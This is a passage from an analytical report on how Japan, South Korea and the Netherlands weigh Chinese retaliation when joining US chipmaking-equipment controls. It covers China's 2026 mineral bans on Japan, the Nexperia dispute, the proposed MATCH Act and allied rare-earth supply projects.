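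That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a ban on American tools alone might have sent more orders to Tokyo Electron. Japan may have feared that CXMT could not open new production lines without the American tools and would buy fewer Japanese tools as a result. It may also have expected Washington to demand a matching Japanese ban, which could have provoked Chinese retaliation. Neither news report includes Japanese government papers that could settle the matter.

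Around the same time, Japan added 42 organisations from around the world to its list of foreign buyers that need closer scrutiny (The Edge Malaysia, 2025). METI (2025) describes the list's purpose as identifying buyers that may be involved in weapons of mass destruction or missiles. The list is not a copy of the American Entity List, and CSIS found that March that no American ally had publicly placed such controls on Chinese AI and chip companies.

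A government can also weaken a control by approving most licence applications. Domino Theory cites a study by Japan's Institute of Developing Economies, which found that Japan's restrictions generally did not reduce its exports, whereas the American foreign direct product rule did. This could reflect lenient licensing, like the growing exceptions to the Cold War embargo on China. But American toolmakers' sales to China were also rising, because Chinese factories were buying unrestricted machines and building up stocks.

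### China's measures against Japan in 2026

The much harsher measures of 2026 followed Prime Minister Takaichi's remark about Taiwan in November 2025. On 6 January China banned exports of dual-use items for Japanese military purposes. *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses* (Chavez, 2026) reports that the ban also covered companies that use such items to make military products for Japan. China's control list contains more than 1,000 dual-use items. The Japanese government called the ban unacceptable, but a day later its chief spokesperson said the ban's scope was still unclear.

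Kyodo News's analysis of Chinese customs data suggests that many civilian buyers lost supplies too (*China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*, Japan Today).

| Material | Chinese exports to Japan in 2026, from data available in early July |
|---|---|
| Dysprosium and terbium | None since January |
| Unalloyed yttrium and scandium | None since January |
| Molybdenum powder | None since January |
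| Some tungsten products | None since February |
| Some gallium products | None from January to April |
| Lead containing antimony | None except in February |
| Rare-earth magnets | Sharp decline, with May 35 percent below April |
| Germanium and graphite | No significant change |

Carmakers also need dysprosium and terbium, so a ban that affected only military buyers should not have reduced those exports to zero. Chinese officials may have refused or delayed civilian licences, or exporters may have stopped applying because they feared punishment. Yet graphite, which Japanese companies had worried about in 2024, kept arriving. The loss of supply was severe for certain materials but fell well short of Akimoto's most expensive scenario, in which all critical minerals are cut off.

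China's commerce ministry also added 20 Japanese entities to its export control list on 29 June, after a first round in February, bringing the total to 40. They included the National Institute for Defense Studies and several Mitsubishi defence contractors. Chinese exporters may not sell the listed entities any dual-use items, and foreign companies may not pass on Chinese-made ones, according to China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026).

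The ministry put another 20 companies on a watch list, including the shipbuilding and engineering company Mitsui E&S. These companies can still receive Chinese goods for civilian use, but exporters must submit a risk assessment and a written promise that the goods will not strengthen Japan's military. The usual time limits for licence decisions do not apply, so officials could delay an order indefinitely without refusing it. In May, Chinese authorities had also detained two employees of the Fuji Electric group over an alleged attempt to take rare-earth products abroad.

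In September China added a restriction on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that chip factories use to deposit thin layers of silicon and other materials. ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026) reports that from 8 September, Chinese importers had to pay customs a deposit of up to 99.2 percent of the purchase price, pending a final ruling on alleged dumping. Japan's government protested and said that it would study the effect on its companies.

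Industrial policy and the Taiwan dispute together explain the measure at least as well as retaliation for Japan's chip controls does, although the choice of product could suggest retaliation. China opened the investigation in January, the day after its dual-use ban, and the deposits help Chinese producers of the gas. They also raise costs for Chinese chip factories, because Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade.

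By October Japan was worried about its supply of yttrium, which its toolmakers need. The Financial Times reported that Tokyo had asked the United States to help persuade China to ease its restrictions before a shortage developed. China's foreign ministry did not confirm the request when asked about the report, according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026). The ministry repeated its justification from June, that China wanted to stop Japan from rearming and acquiring nuclear weapons.

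### What the Taiwan dispute can show about chip controls

Chinese ministries did not list chip controls among their public reasons for punishing Japan, so it would be wrong to attribute the losses of 2026 to equipment restrictions. Beijing also cares about Taiwan more than almost any other issue, so its willingness to withhold dysprosium over Taiwan is weak evidence of the chance, p, that it would do so over a servicing ban.

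The dispute is better evidence about R, the harm China could inflict, but it also tests whether Japan relaxes chip controls when minerals run short. Japan issued controls a week after Takaichi's remark, and they took effect in February 2026 despite the January ban. In its June statement of trade policy (METI 2026), the ministry chose to address China's Export Control Law through consultations and left open a WTO complaint. The statement also listed American tariffs among the disputes, which suggests that Japan saw both China and the United States as sources of economic pressure.

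China's retaliation over Taiwan could make Japan more or less likely to support chip controls. In the earlier invented example, joining a control was worth 4.5 to an ally, but lost sales of 2 and a 30 percent chance of losing 10 brought the expected cost to 5, so the ally stayed out. Suppose China has already imposed 6 of those 10 over Taiwan and will maintain them whatever Japan does about chips. Joining now risks only the remaining 4, so the expected cost falls to 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.2 and the ally joins. But if Beijing offered to restore the lost 6 in return for looser chip controls, Japan would forgo that 6 by keeping them, raising the cost to at least 8. China is not known to have made such an offer.

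Japan's five largest chip equipment makers sold 10 percent less to China in the year to March 2026, their first such decline. Global Times' *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs ‘backfire’* (2026) cites Nikkei Asia's explanation that Beijing was promoting domestic suppliers, and quotes Chinese experts who also blame Japan's controls. If Chinese customers are leaving anyway, a new control costs Japan less in future sales. Toolmakers may still oppose one because it would give their remaining customers another reason to switch suppliers.

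The MATCH Act could force Tokyo to choose more openly. The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a revised version of the bill in April 2026, but it was still not law in October (Timewell, 2026). Japan has no known official position on the bill, whereas the Dutch trade minister has objected to it in parliament. Japan's silence does not imply consent, since its officials may have hoped to negotiate another exemption in private, as they did in 2024. A public quarrel with Washington would also have been badly timed while they needed help with yttrium.

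### South Korean factories in China

South Korea's position is different because its two largest chipmakers manufacture in China. By common industry estimates, Samsung makes about 40 percent of its NAND flash memory, which stores data in phones and computers, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes a similar share of its DRAM, or working memory, in Wuxi. Both companies need American machines, which the US government can withhold, to maintain and modernise these factories. The factories are also exposed to Chinese inspections, fines and boycotts.

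Before announcing the October 2022 controls, American officials planned to spare the two companies the worst effects, the South China Morning Post reported at the time. Washington gave them one-year exemptions that month and open-ended permission a year later. In August 2025 the Commerce Department revoked that permission, effective at the end of the year. It said it intended to license equipment needed to run existing factories, but not equipment to expand or upgrade them.

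The companies then received licences covering only 2026, according to unnamed sources in LexisNexis' *U.S. approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. Annual renewal gives American officials regular leverage over Seoul. This leverage is part of U in the participation condition, the American penalty an ally avoids by cooperating, even if no one announces a penalty.

The factories also make it harder to attribute South Korean decisions to fear of retaliation. If Seoul asks Washington to relax a control, it may want to protect the revenue from billions of dollars of existing investment, fear that China would retaliate against the same factories, or both. Outsiders could tell these motives apart more easily if a company with nothing to lose from the control itself lobbied against it, as Toyota did in Japan. No equally clear South Korean case is known.

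### Micron, rare earths and Hanwha

The Micron ban tested whether South Korea would help the United States when China retaliated against an American firm. In April 2023, while Chinese regulators were reviewing Micron's products, the Financial Times reported that the White House had asked Seoul to urge Samsung and SK Hynix not to make up the lost supply if China banned Micron. Beijing announced the ban on 21 May. Micron later said the ban put a low-double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue at risk.

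The day after the ban, South Korea's vice trade minister, Jang Young-jin, said publicly that Samsung and SK Hynix would make their own judgement. This polite refusal to intervene is on the record, whereas the American request is known from unnamed sources. The two companies compete directly with Micron and stood to gain its customers, which would have been enough of a motive without a Chinese threat. The government also had little legal basis for stopping ordinary memory sales. Fear of China could still explain the refusal, because Beijing might have punished Korean firms for helping Micron.

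The gains to Korean firms are hard to measure. The memory industry was in a severe slump in 2023, so their sales could fall even as they took business from Micron. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because its business there had not recovered. Chinese memory makers also benefited, so South Korea could have saved only part of Micron's lost business even if its firms had not replaced Micron's sales.

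China put more direct pressure on South Korean companies in 2025. That April, the Korea Economic Daily reported that the Chinese commerce ministry had written to several of them, warning that they could face sanctions if they sold products containing Chinese rare earths to American defence firms. The newspaper relied on government and company sources, and the ministry did not publish the letters. If the report is accurate, Beijing was using Korean manufacturers to keep Chinese rare earths from the American military, not punishing South Korea for a chip control.

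The Hanwha case is much better documented. On 14 October 2025 the Chinese commerce ministry barred people and organisations in China from doing business with five American subsidiaries of Hanwha Ocean, a South Korean shipbuilder. One was the Philadelphia shipyard that Hanwha had bought in 2024 and promised to expand with a $5 billion investment. The ministry said the subsidiaries had assisted a US government investigation into China's shipping and shipbuilding industries. Because the ministry named both the targets and the policy it was responding to, this is one of the clearest cases of market exclusion against an allied company.

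The immediate losses were probably modest because the subsidiaries operated mainly in the United States, but Hanwha Ocean's shares fell about 6 percent that day. China suspended the sanctions for a year in November under the Busan truce, after Washington agreed to suspend port fees on Chinese ships. South Korea did not have to cancel the Philadelphia investment, so the episode is weak evidence that such pressure changes allied policy. A South Korean chip company could still have concluded that Beijing would punish it for an American measure its own government had not adopted.

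### How Seoul justifies partial alignment

South Korea restricts some transfers of chip technology to China but usually presents this as protection for its own industry. According to a Semiconductor Industry Association report cited by CSIS, Seoul has repeatedly used an industrial secrets law to stop companies from transferring technology to mainland China, even when the technology had no direct military use. Washington also wants these restrictions, but South Korea would have wanted to protect its trade secrets anyway. Presenting the restrictions as industrial protection also gives Beijing less reason to treat them as hostile.

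In a 2023 essay for CSIS, the economist Wonho Yeon recommended this kind of approach. The essay's title calls for "Increased (but Quiet) Export Control Coordination with the United States". The preference for quiet suggests fear of Chinese retaliation, or a wish to avoid looking subordinate to Washington to the public at home. Concerns about lost sales or Washington's reliability would not explain it, because keeping a control secret would not reduce the lost sales or make Washington more reliable.

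The American rules of December 2024 covered South Korean chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory. The memory restriction mattered to Samsung because China had provided about 30 percent of Samsung's high-bandwidth memory revenue in the first half of that year, according to Reuters. South Korea's trade ministry said that it expected the effect on Korean toolmakers to be limited and that it would consult Washington. It did not adopt equivalent controls to win an exemption.

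South Korea gave up some authority over its own exports by leaving the control to Washington, but it avoided having to announce a measure against China. If sovereignty had been its main concern, it would have had good reason to write an equivalent rule and make its own licensing decisions. Its choice is more consistent with fear of retaliation, though officials may also have hoped to negotiate more lenient treatment. In September of that year, Trade Minister Cheong In-kyo had said that Washington should offer allies more incentives to cooperate.

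On a visit to Washington in August 2025, President Lee Jae-myung said that South Korea could no longer rely on the United States for security and China for economic growth, because American policy had changed. He added that South Korea still had to manage its relations with China because it was such a close neighbour. He did not say how much of this caution came from existing trade and how much from fear of Chinese retaliation.

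Japan went further than South Korea in restricting chip equipment, even though it received the more explicit warning from China over chip controls and later lost access to more Chinese minerals. Japan had a stronger security motive, no memory factories in China comparable to South Korea's, and an American exemption to protect. These differences probably mattered more than China's direct threats, although South Korea's experience in the THAAD dispute may have made explicit warnings to Seoul unnecessary.

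## Decisions in the Netherlands and the European Union

Unlike South Korea, the Netherlands has written its own controls on chipmaking equipment, and it has widened them twice despite Chinese protests. But in late 2026 Dutch ministers were lobbying the US Congress to stop the MATCH Act, which would require much tighter limits.

### Ministers' decisions from 2023 to 2025

On 8 March 2023 the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, wrote to parliament that the Netherlands would require licences for the more advanced DUV immersion machines. She said the policy was meant to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, avoid long-term dependence on other countries, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. Restricting ASML's sales might protect that leadership by slowing future Chinese competitors, but it would also leave the company less money for research. Schreinemacher said the government had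 kept the measure narrow to avoid disrupting supply chains. Her letter named neither ASML nor China, so it did not discuss how Beijing might react.

The government had been divided. That spring, Miller wrote that Dutch industry had warned of the financial cost, while the defence ministry reportedly backed some of the restrictions. Dutch public opinion of China had also worsened, which made the security case easier to accept.

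Two weeks after the letter, Chinese ambassador Tan Jian told the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Dutch alignment would have consequences. He would not speculate about countermeasures, but said that China "won't just swallow this". The decision in principle had already been made, but officials had not yet published the rule and could still have narrowed it. They do not seem to have done so. In March ASML expected the rule to cover its NXT:2000i and all newer models, and the text of 30 June covered the same models.

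Three days after the Dutch published the rule, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium. The Netherlands may not have been the main target, because the requirement applied to every buyer and the US Treasury secretary was due in Beijing that week. The Dutch rule took effect on 1 September as planned, a month after the Chinese licensing began.

| Dutch announcement | In force | Equipment covered | Chinese response |
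|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2023, rule published 30 June | 1 September 2023 | Newer DUV immersion machines and some deposition tools | Ambassador's warning; gallium and germanium licences for all countries |
| 6 September 2024 | 7 September 2024 | Two older DUV immersion models | Statement of dissatisfaction |
| 15 January 2025 | 1 April 2025 | More measuring and inspection equipment | No known countermeasure |

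The government softened the first control by licensing deliveries that ASML had promised for 2023. On 1 January 2024, ASML disclosed that the government had partly revoked a licence for some of its machines. The revocation affected a few Chinese customers. Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked for those deliveries to stop.

In August 2024, while Washington was seeking further limits, Prime Minister Dick Schoof called ASML's economic interests "extremely important" and said the government would weigh them against other risks. A week later his trade minister, Reinette Klever, extended the licence requirement to two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i. She said technological progress had increased the security risk.

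American rules already restricted sales of these two models to advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch extension mainly meant that ASML would apply for its licences in The Hague instead of Washington, and the company expected no financial impact. The Dutch government could have left the restriction to Washington, as South Korea did that December. Instead it took responsibility for a measure that Beijing opposed and gained control of the licences. This is fairly good evidence that retaliation was not its main concern.

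Decisions about servicing are harder to trace. ASML needs Dutch licences for certain spare parts and software updates, and Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that the government planned to let some of ASML's servicing licences for China expire. According to CSIS, the Dutch and Japanese governments often acted discreetly when they restricted the supply and servicing of advanced Chinese factories, because they were trying to minimise Chinese retaliation. But a substantial gap remained in February 2025, when Hawkins and colleagues reported that the Trump administration was still asking the Dutch to keep ASML's engineers from maintaining equipment in China. The Dutch government does not publish its decisions on ASML's individual licences, so officials could refuse a shipment without provoking Beijing, or approve one because they feared Beijing, without outsiders knowing.

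### Nexperia

The harshest Chinese pressure on the Netherlands followed a dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia rather than an export control. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, which often cost a few cents and go into almost every car. The Chinese company Wingtech has owned it since 2019. Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain but sends about 70 percent of its output to a factory in Dongguan, China, for packaging. The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, and the affiliates rule of 29 September 2025 extended the restrictions to Nexperia.

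The next day the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, became the first minister to invoke a 1952 law on the availability of goods. His order let him block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia's future in Europe or the supply of its chips. He cited serious management failings and feared that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production to China. The order left Wingtech as the owner and allowed production to continue. Separately, other Nexperia managers went to a business court in Amsterdam, which suspended Zhang and transferred control of the shares to an administrator.

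| Date in 2025 | Event | Days after the Dutch order |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Karremans issues the order | 0 |
| 4 October | China bans exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations | 4 |
| 12 October | The Dutch government discloses the order | 12 |
| 28 October | Honda stops production at a factory in Mexico | 28 |
| About 7 November | Some chip exports resume | 38 |
| 19 November | Karremans suspends the order | 50 |

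Carmakers ran short within weeks because they kept small stocks of these chips and needed months to test and approve replacements. Honda also cut production in the United States and Canada, and the German supplier Bosch reduced working hours at one of its factories. The losses support Akimoto's assumption that a missing part can stop a factory even if it makes up a tiny share of the product's value. Most of the losses fell on companies outside the Netherlands, so the Dutch government faced pressure from its allies as well as from China.

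The Dutch government suspended its order 46 days after China's export ban, while Canada took ten months to relax its electric-car tariff after China restricted Canadian farm exports. This suggests that withholding a part can work much faster than refusing to buy a crop. But it is unclear how much the ban achieved. China began to allow chip exports soon after Trump and Xi met in Busan, before Karremans suspended the order, and he called the suspension a gesture of goodwill. He also said of the original order that he would make the same decision again. The court's measures stayed in place, and in February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management.

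The companies had not settled their dispute by July 2026, when Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, by then the Dutch trade minister, visited Beijing. China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, asked the Netherlands to keep chip supplies stable and resolve company disputes properly, according to *MOFCOM urges the Netherlands to stabilize semiconductor supply chains* (Chen, 2026). The two governments agreed only to create favourable conditions for the companies to settle the dispute themselves, as *China, Netherlands agree to help firms resolve Nexperia dispute* (Xinhua, 2026) reports.

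Karremans's order did not restrict exports to China, so it is weak evidence about how Beijing would respond to a ban on servicing ASML's machines. However, court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace Zhang to be exempted from the coming rule. The Dutch government denied acting at Washington's request, but CSIS thinks American pressure connected with the rule contributed to the intervention.

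Europe still added chip controls during the crisis. On 15 November 2025, four days before Karremans suspended his order, a revised EU list of dual-use items took effect, and every member state now requires export licences for several more kinds of chipmaking and testing equipment. The European Commission had approved the list before the Nexperia dispute, but member states and the European Parliament could still have objected in October. But the additions were modest and several countries already controlled the same goods, so the list does not show how Europe would respond to a demand for much tighter limits.

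### What the MATCH Act would require

The MATCH Act is such a demand. Its sponsors introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the Senate version that month (U.S. Senate, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, 2026).

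The MATCH Act would bar all suppliers from selling "chokepoint" equipment, meaning essential machines that China cannot make for itself, to any customer in China. This would include at least DUV immersion lithography machines and cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes in memory chips at very low temperatures. The bill would also restrict supplies, servicing and technical support to every chip factory run by SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong or Huawei. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt comparable controls, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. If they could not show progress by then, the Commerce Department would have to control their companies' equipment using the foreign direct product rule, though the department could delay this with a national security waiver.

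Some of these terms have changed as the bill has moved through Congress. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version from June, would give allies 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 days. Press reports in November still described a 150-day deadline. The June version would exempt existing factories owned by companies based outside China from the nationwide ban on chokepoint equipment, which could help Samsung and SK Hynix. Washington could lift its controls once an ally had matched them, but would have to reimpose them if the ally later weakened its rules, including by approving licences more freely. The measure would expire after five years.

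The Netherlands' first control took effect 177 days after it was announced, so a 150-day deadline would be tight. But the second took effect the day after its announcement, and the third after 76 days. A willing government could probably meet the deadline under existing law. In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan both controlled equipment beyond what the Wassenaar Arrangement covers, although CSIS argues that they cannot do so.

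The sponsors want to close two gaps in the present rules. The rules mostly restrict particular Chinese factories, which can obtain machines through front companies, and the rules are stricter for American toolmakers than for Dutch or Japanese ones. Senator Pete Ricketts said the current situation "puts American companies last". Supporters also defend chip controls on military grounds. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called it prudent to seek partnership with allies first and to impose American controls only if that failed.

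The threat of American control would change the participation condition. In the earlier invented example, an ally that stayed out avoided 2 in lost sales but gave up 3 in security. If Washington could enforce the same control on the ally's companies anyway, the ally would bear the loss and gain the security whether it joined or not. The main remaining drawback of writing its own rule would be any extra retaliation. A 30 percent chance of losing 10 is an expected loss of 3, so the ally would write its own rule only if it valued controlling its own licences at more than 3. The MATCH Act could therefore make fear of China matter more to an ally's decision if Beijing punished voluntary controls more harshly than American ones.

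### The defence bill and the Dutch campaign

On 5 December 2026 the MATCH Act was not yet law, but its supporters had tied it to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. According to *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), a report from the Dutch news agency ANP published by Dagblad010, Congress would vote in mid-December and would almost certainly pass the MATCH Act if it was still tied to the defence bill.

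Dutch ministers had been trying to stop the MATCH Act for months. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) described a June trip to Washington as the second in a short time. In November Sjoerdsma told parliament that removing the act from the defence bill was now his main priority, Xinhua reported. He also said the Netherlands would keep trying to stop the act from taking effect even if Congress passed it, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026).

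The campaign intensified in early December. The Dutch parliament wrote to American lawmakers, and The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to appeal directly to Congress. Jetten was also due to raise the MATCH Act with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami. But support for the bill in Washington had grown since press reports about suspected Chinese spying connected with Nvidia (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*), a development the Dutch had no influence over.

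### The objections, by reason

European leaders objected mostly on sovereignty grounds. Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" because it was unilateral and reached beyond American territory, according to Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron, beside him in Paris on 2 December, said Europe must show solidarity with a member state under economic pressure, but did not name the United States.

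The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, made the same objection during a visit to Beijing. "We don't want unilateral decisions that have extraterritorial effects," he told reporters. On 30 November the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies' controls "must be agreed, not imposed". Chen (2026) repeats both remarks in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The newspaper has an interest in stressing Western disagreements, but the article takes Berendsen's words from Reuters.

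| Reason for objecting | Who gave it in public in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Jetten, Sjoerdsma, Berendsen, Šefčovič and the Dutch foreign ministry |
| Lost sales or wider economic harm | Ten Dutch lawmakers, in a motion |
| Faster Chinese substitution | ASML's finance chief and unnamed Dutch and European officials |
| Fear of Chinese retaliation | None of these politicians; CSIS raised it |

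Macron's remark does not fit easily into the table, but it suggests that he saw Washington as a source of economic coercion. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, told Bloomberg that all EU instruments remained available, though he added that France would not react impulsively. Those instruments would include the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that many associate with Chinese pressure but that could become part of a dispute with the United States.

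Šefčovič also argued the bill was unnecessary because European controls were effective and there was "no leakage". This may be true of illegal shipments, but the sponsors had complained about legal ones. Bonnet and colleagues estimated that American restrictions had greatly increased EU sales of the same equipment to China. European companies could make most of those sales without breaking European rules.

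Dutch politicians have mentioned lost sales less often than sovereignty, even though the bill threatens most of ASML's expected business in China. Ten lawmakers said in a motion that the bill would harm Dutch and European economic interests. Sjoerdsma came close to a commercial argument when he said that the restrictions went "too far" because they covered equipment that could not make AI chips. His objection is reasonable for some of the tools but weaker for DUV immersion machines, since SMIC used DUV equipment to make its 7-nanometre chip. The bill's sponsors want to restrict these machines even for older chips because they doubt that anyone can reliably tell what each factory will use them for.

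Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, made the substitution argument in October, according to Stanciuc: China will develop its own machines faster if it cannot buy ASML's. *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026) reports that the letter warned that Congress could undermine the technological lead it wanted to protect. ASML has a commercial interest in the substitution argument, which may still be correct.

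China is trying to replace foreign chipmaking equipment even without a ban. CSIS reports that in December 2025 Beijing introduced a rule requiring chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. Yet Chinese lithography machines meet only about 1 percent of the country's needs. A ban would give Chinese engineers a stronger incentive to catch up, but it would also deny Chinese factories machines they cannot replace for now. Whether it helps the allies depends on how many years China would need to build good enough machines, and the objectors have not published an estimate.

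### Why ministers seldom mention retaliation

Analysts openly discuss the danger of Chinese retaliation. CSIS notes that the Netherlands depends on critical Chinese imports and that China adopted regulations in April 2026 combining its export controls and anti-sanctions powers in one system. It expects that a sweeping American law would almost certainly lead Beijing to use these powers more. In their reported statements, Jetten, Sjoerdsma, Berendsen, Šefčovič and Macron did not give the danger of retaliation as a reason for opposing the bill.

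Dutch ministers may not expect much retaliation if Washington imposes the controls, because Beijing could hardly blame the Dutch for a law they had fought. But the Dutch would not have that defense if they adopted matching controls themselves to meet the deadline. The Nexperia case is also a warning, because China withheld chips from European carmakers that had no part in the Dutch decision. The ministers are unlikely to have overlooked the risk.

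Alternatively, ministers may fear retaliation but avoid saying so because they don't want to encourage it. If Sjoerdsma told parliament that magnet shortages worried him more than lost ASML sales, Chinese officials would learn which threat to make. Ministers who reasoned this way would raise the danger in private and tighten controls quietly. The discreet Dutch approach to servicing fits this explanation. So does Japan's behaviour in 2024, when officials reportedly discussed mineral supplies with Washington but said little in public. However, public silence alone doesn't prove that ministers fear retaliation.

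Ministers may also be choosing arguments for their American audience. Members of Congress who want to resist Beijing are unlikely to drop a bill because an ally fears Chinese retaliation, but they might listen to a warning that the bill would help Chinese toolmakers. If this were the whole explanation, ministers should speak more frankly about retaliation at home, but Sjoerdsma stressed sovereignty in the Dutch parliament too. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because American and Chinese diplomats can follow those debates. Confidential briefings to Dutch lawmakers would be better evidence.

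The simplest explanation is that the other objections are strong enough on their own. The Dutch resisted copying American policy in 2022, before China had retaliated over chips, and a bill that lets Washington regulate ASML would offend many governments even if they had nothing to fear from Beijing. In 2024 the Dutch government accepted a greater risk of retaliation to regain control of its licences, which also supports this view.

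The Netherlands has not offered to match the MATCH Act's restrictions under its own law, as it did with the two older ASML models. Lost sales probably explain this. Extending Dutch controls to the older models in 2024 cost ASML almost nothing, while the new restrictions could cost it billions of euros a year. Sovereignty alone cannot be the reason, because the Dutch would still decide on licences under a Dutch rule. Fear of retaliation may also have grown since the Nexperia dispute. A narrower American request would make it easier to distinguish this fear from concern about lost sales. If Washington promised to compensate ASML and the Dutch still refused to stop servicing even a few advanced Chinese factories, lost sales would be a much less convincing explanation.

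### Consultations with Beijing

The Netherlands has also kept a channel open to China on export controls. Berendsen met Foreign Minister Wang Yi in Beijing on 25 November 2026, and the two countries issued a joint statement, *Declaration of Common Understanding between the Netherlands and China* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). In it, they recognised the importance of close communication on semiconductor technology "through existing channels" and "reaffirmed the importance of the bilateral export control consultations".

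The Chinese text of the declaration, reproduced in Yicai's *中荷外长共识声明* (2026), uses the looser word "dialogue" for the export-control talks. It uses "consultations" only for new talks on multilateral affairs and arms control, while the English version uses "consultations" for all three. This small difference is evidence against reading the declaration as a Dutch promise to seek China's consent. Neither version commits either country to change any export control.

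The Netherlands and China both have practical reasons to talk, since Dutch companies need Chinese minerals and Chinese factories need parts for their ASML machines. The EU has a similar dialogue with Beijing, and China's commerce ministry reported progress in those talks in July, according to China Daily's *China-EU talks yield progress in Brussels* (2026). Such talks could make retaliation less likely by letting Dutch officials explain a planned control before they announce it, but they also give Beijing a chance to make threats in private.

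Zhang (2026), in *Dutch FM concludes China visit amid efforts to adjust China ties*, another Global Times article, cites Chinese experts who saw the visit as part of an effort by the Dutch government, in office since February, to repair relations after disputes over semiconductors. The declaration fits that reading, but it is also consistent with a government that wants calmer relations with Beijing while keeping its existing controls. The Netherlands had not withdrawn any of its licence requirements for chipmaking equipment, and in parliament the day after the declaration, Sjoerdsma defended its right to set them.

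## Results of efforts to reduce the cost of retaliation

An ally that keeps its controls can try to make Chinese retaliation less damaging or less likely. Governments have paid for new mineral supplies and stockpiles, which lower R, the harm from a cut-off. They have also promised to share losses, which would raise C, the compensation an ally receives. They have discussed joint penalties, which would lower p, the chance that China retaliates. So far only the spending on new supply has produced results that outsiders can measure.

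### Japan's programme after 2010

Japan started looking for other suppliers after China obstructed its rare-earth imports in 2010. In 2011, the Japan Organization for Metals and Energy Security (JOGMEC), a state company, and the trading firm Sojitz provided about $130 million in loans and equity to Lynas, an Australian mining company. Teer credits this money with getting Lynas's mine started while Chinese overproduction was pushing prices down. The same fall in prices helped bankrupt the American producer Molycorp in 2015. Lynas now mines just over 7 percent of the world's rare earths.

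China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from 90 percent in 2010 to about 60 percent in 2024, at low cost. Investment in Lynas, including about €123 million added in 2023, came to less than 2 percent of the ¥2.6 trillion that the Nomura Research Institute estimates a one-year cut-off would cost. Japanese manufacturers also helped reduce the share by recycling more and redesigning products to use less rare-earth material.

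The programme did much less for heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium. Japan still bought nearly all of both from China when Sojitz began importing heavy rare earths from Lynas in October 2025. China stopped exporting them to Japan about two months later. In July 2026, *Can the US and its allies break China's grip on rare earths* (Seth 2026) reported that Japan was still short of supplies. Fifteen years of diversification had made a general embargo less dangerous, but Beijing could still withhold materials that Japan still bought mainly from China.

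### Heavy rare earths and the spending of 2025–26

When China introduced its rare-earth licences in April 2025, no company outside China refined heavy rare earths on a commercial scale. The table lists the main projects, with the dates Teer gave in spring 2026. The table also includes samarium, a lighter metal that China restricts under the same notice.

| Project | Material and planned output | Date |
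|---|---|---|
| Lynas, Australia and Malaysia | Dysprosium and terbium | Deliveries to Japan since October 2025 |
| Lynas, expansion | Samarium, then up to four heavy rare earths including yttrium | April 2026 for samarium, mid-2027 for the rest |
| MP Materials, California | Large-scale refining of heavy rare earths | Mid-2026 |
| Caremag, France | 15 percent of world dysprosium and terbium | None specified |
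| Solvay with British and American partners | Enough samarium to meet demand for the most heat-resistant magnets | Within three to five years of November 2025 |

The yttrium date matters most for chip controls because Japan's toolmakers need yttrium. If Lynas keeps to its schedule, Japan will have an alternative source from mid-2027. Lynas has reserved 75 percent of its heavy rare earths for Japanese industry, so European and Korean buyers will have to compete for the rest.

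Most of the new public money protects producers against low prices. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced that it would buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials. It also guaranteed the company at least $110 a kilogram for ten years for its neodymium and praseodymium, the main magnet metals. In March 2026 JOGMEC and Sojitz agreed to buy 5,000 tonnes of these metals a year from Lynas until 2038 at the same minimum price. If Chinese producers drove the market price down to $60, the Japanese buyers would pay $50 a kilogram above it, or $250 million a year, and Lynas would stay in business. Both guarantees cover light rare earths, for which dependence on China is less severe, but they also support the supply of heavy rare earths because the same mines produce both.

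Some of the larger American sums are less certain to be paid. The US government says it mobilised $30 billion for critical minerals between July 2025 and February 2026, but this includes letters of interest, which do not oblige anyone to pay. The $1.6 billion of government support announced by USA Rare Earth, the magnet company that China later blacklisted, was in the form of a letter of intent.

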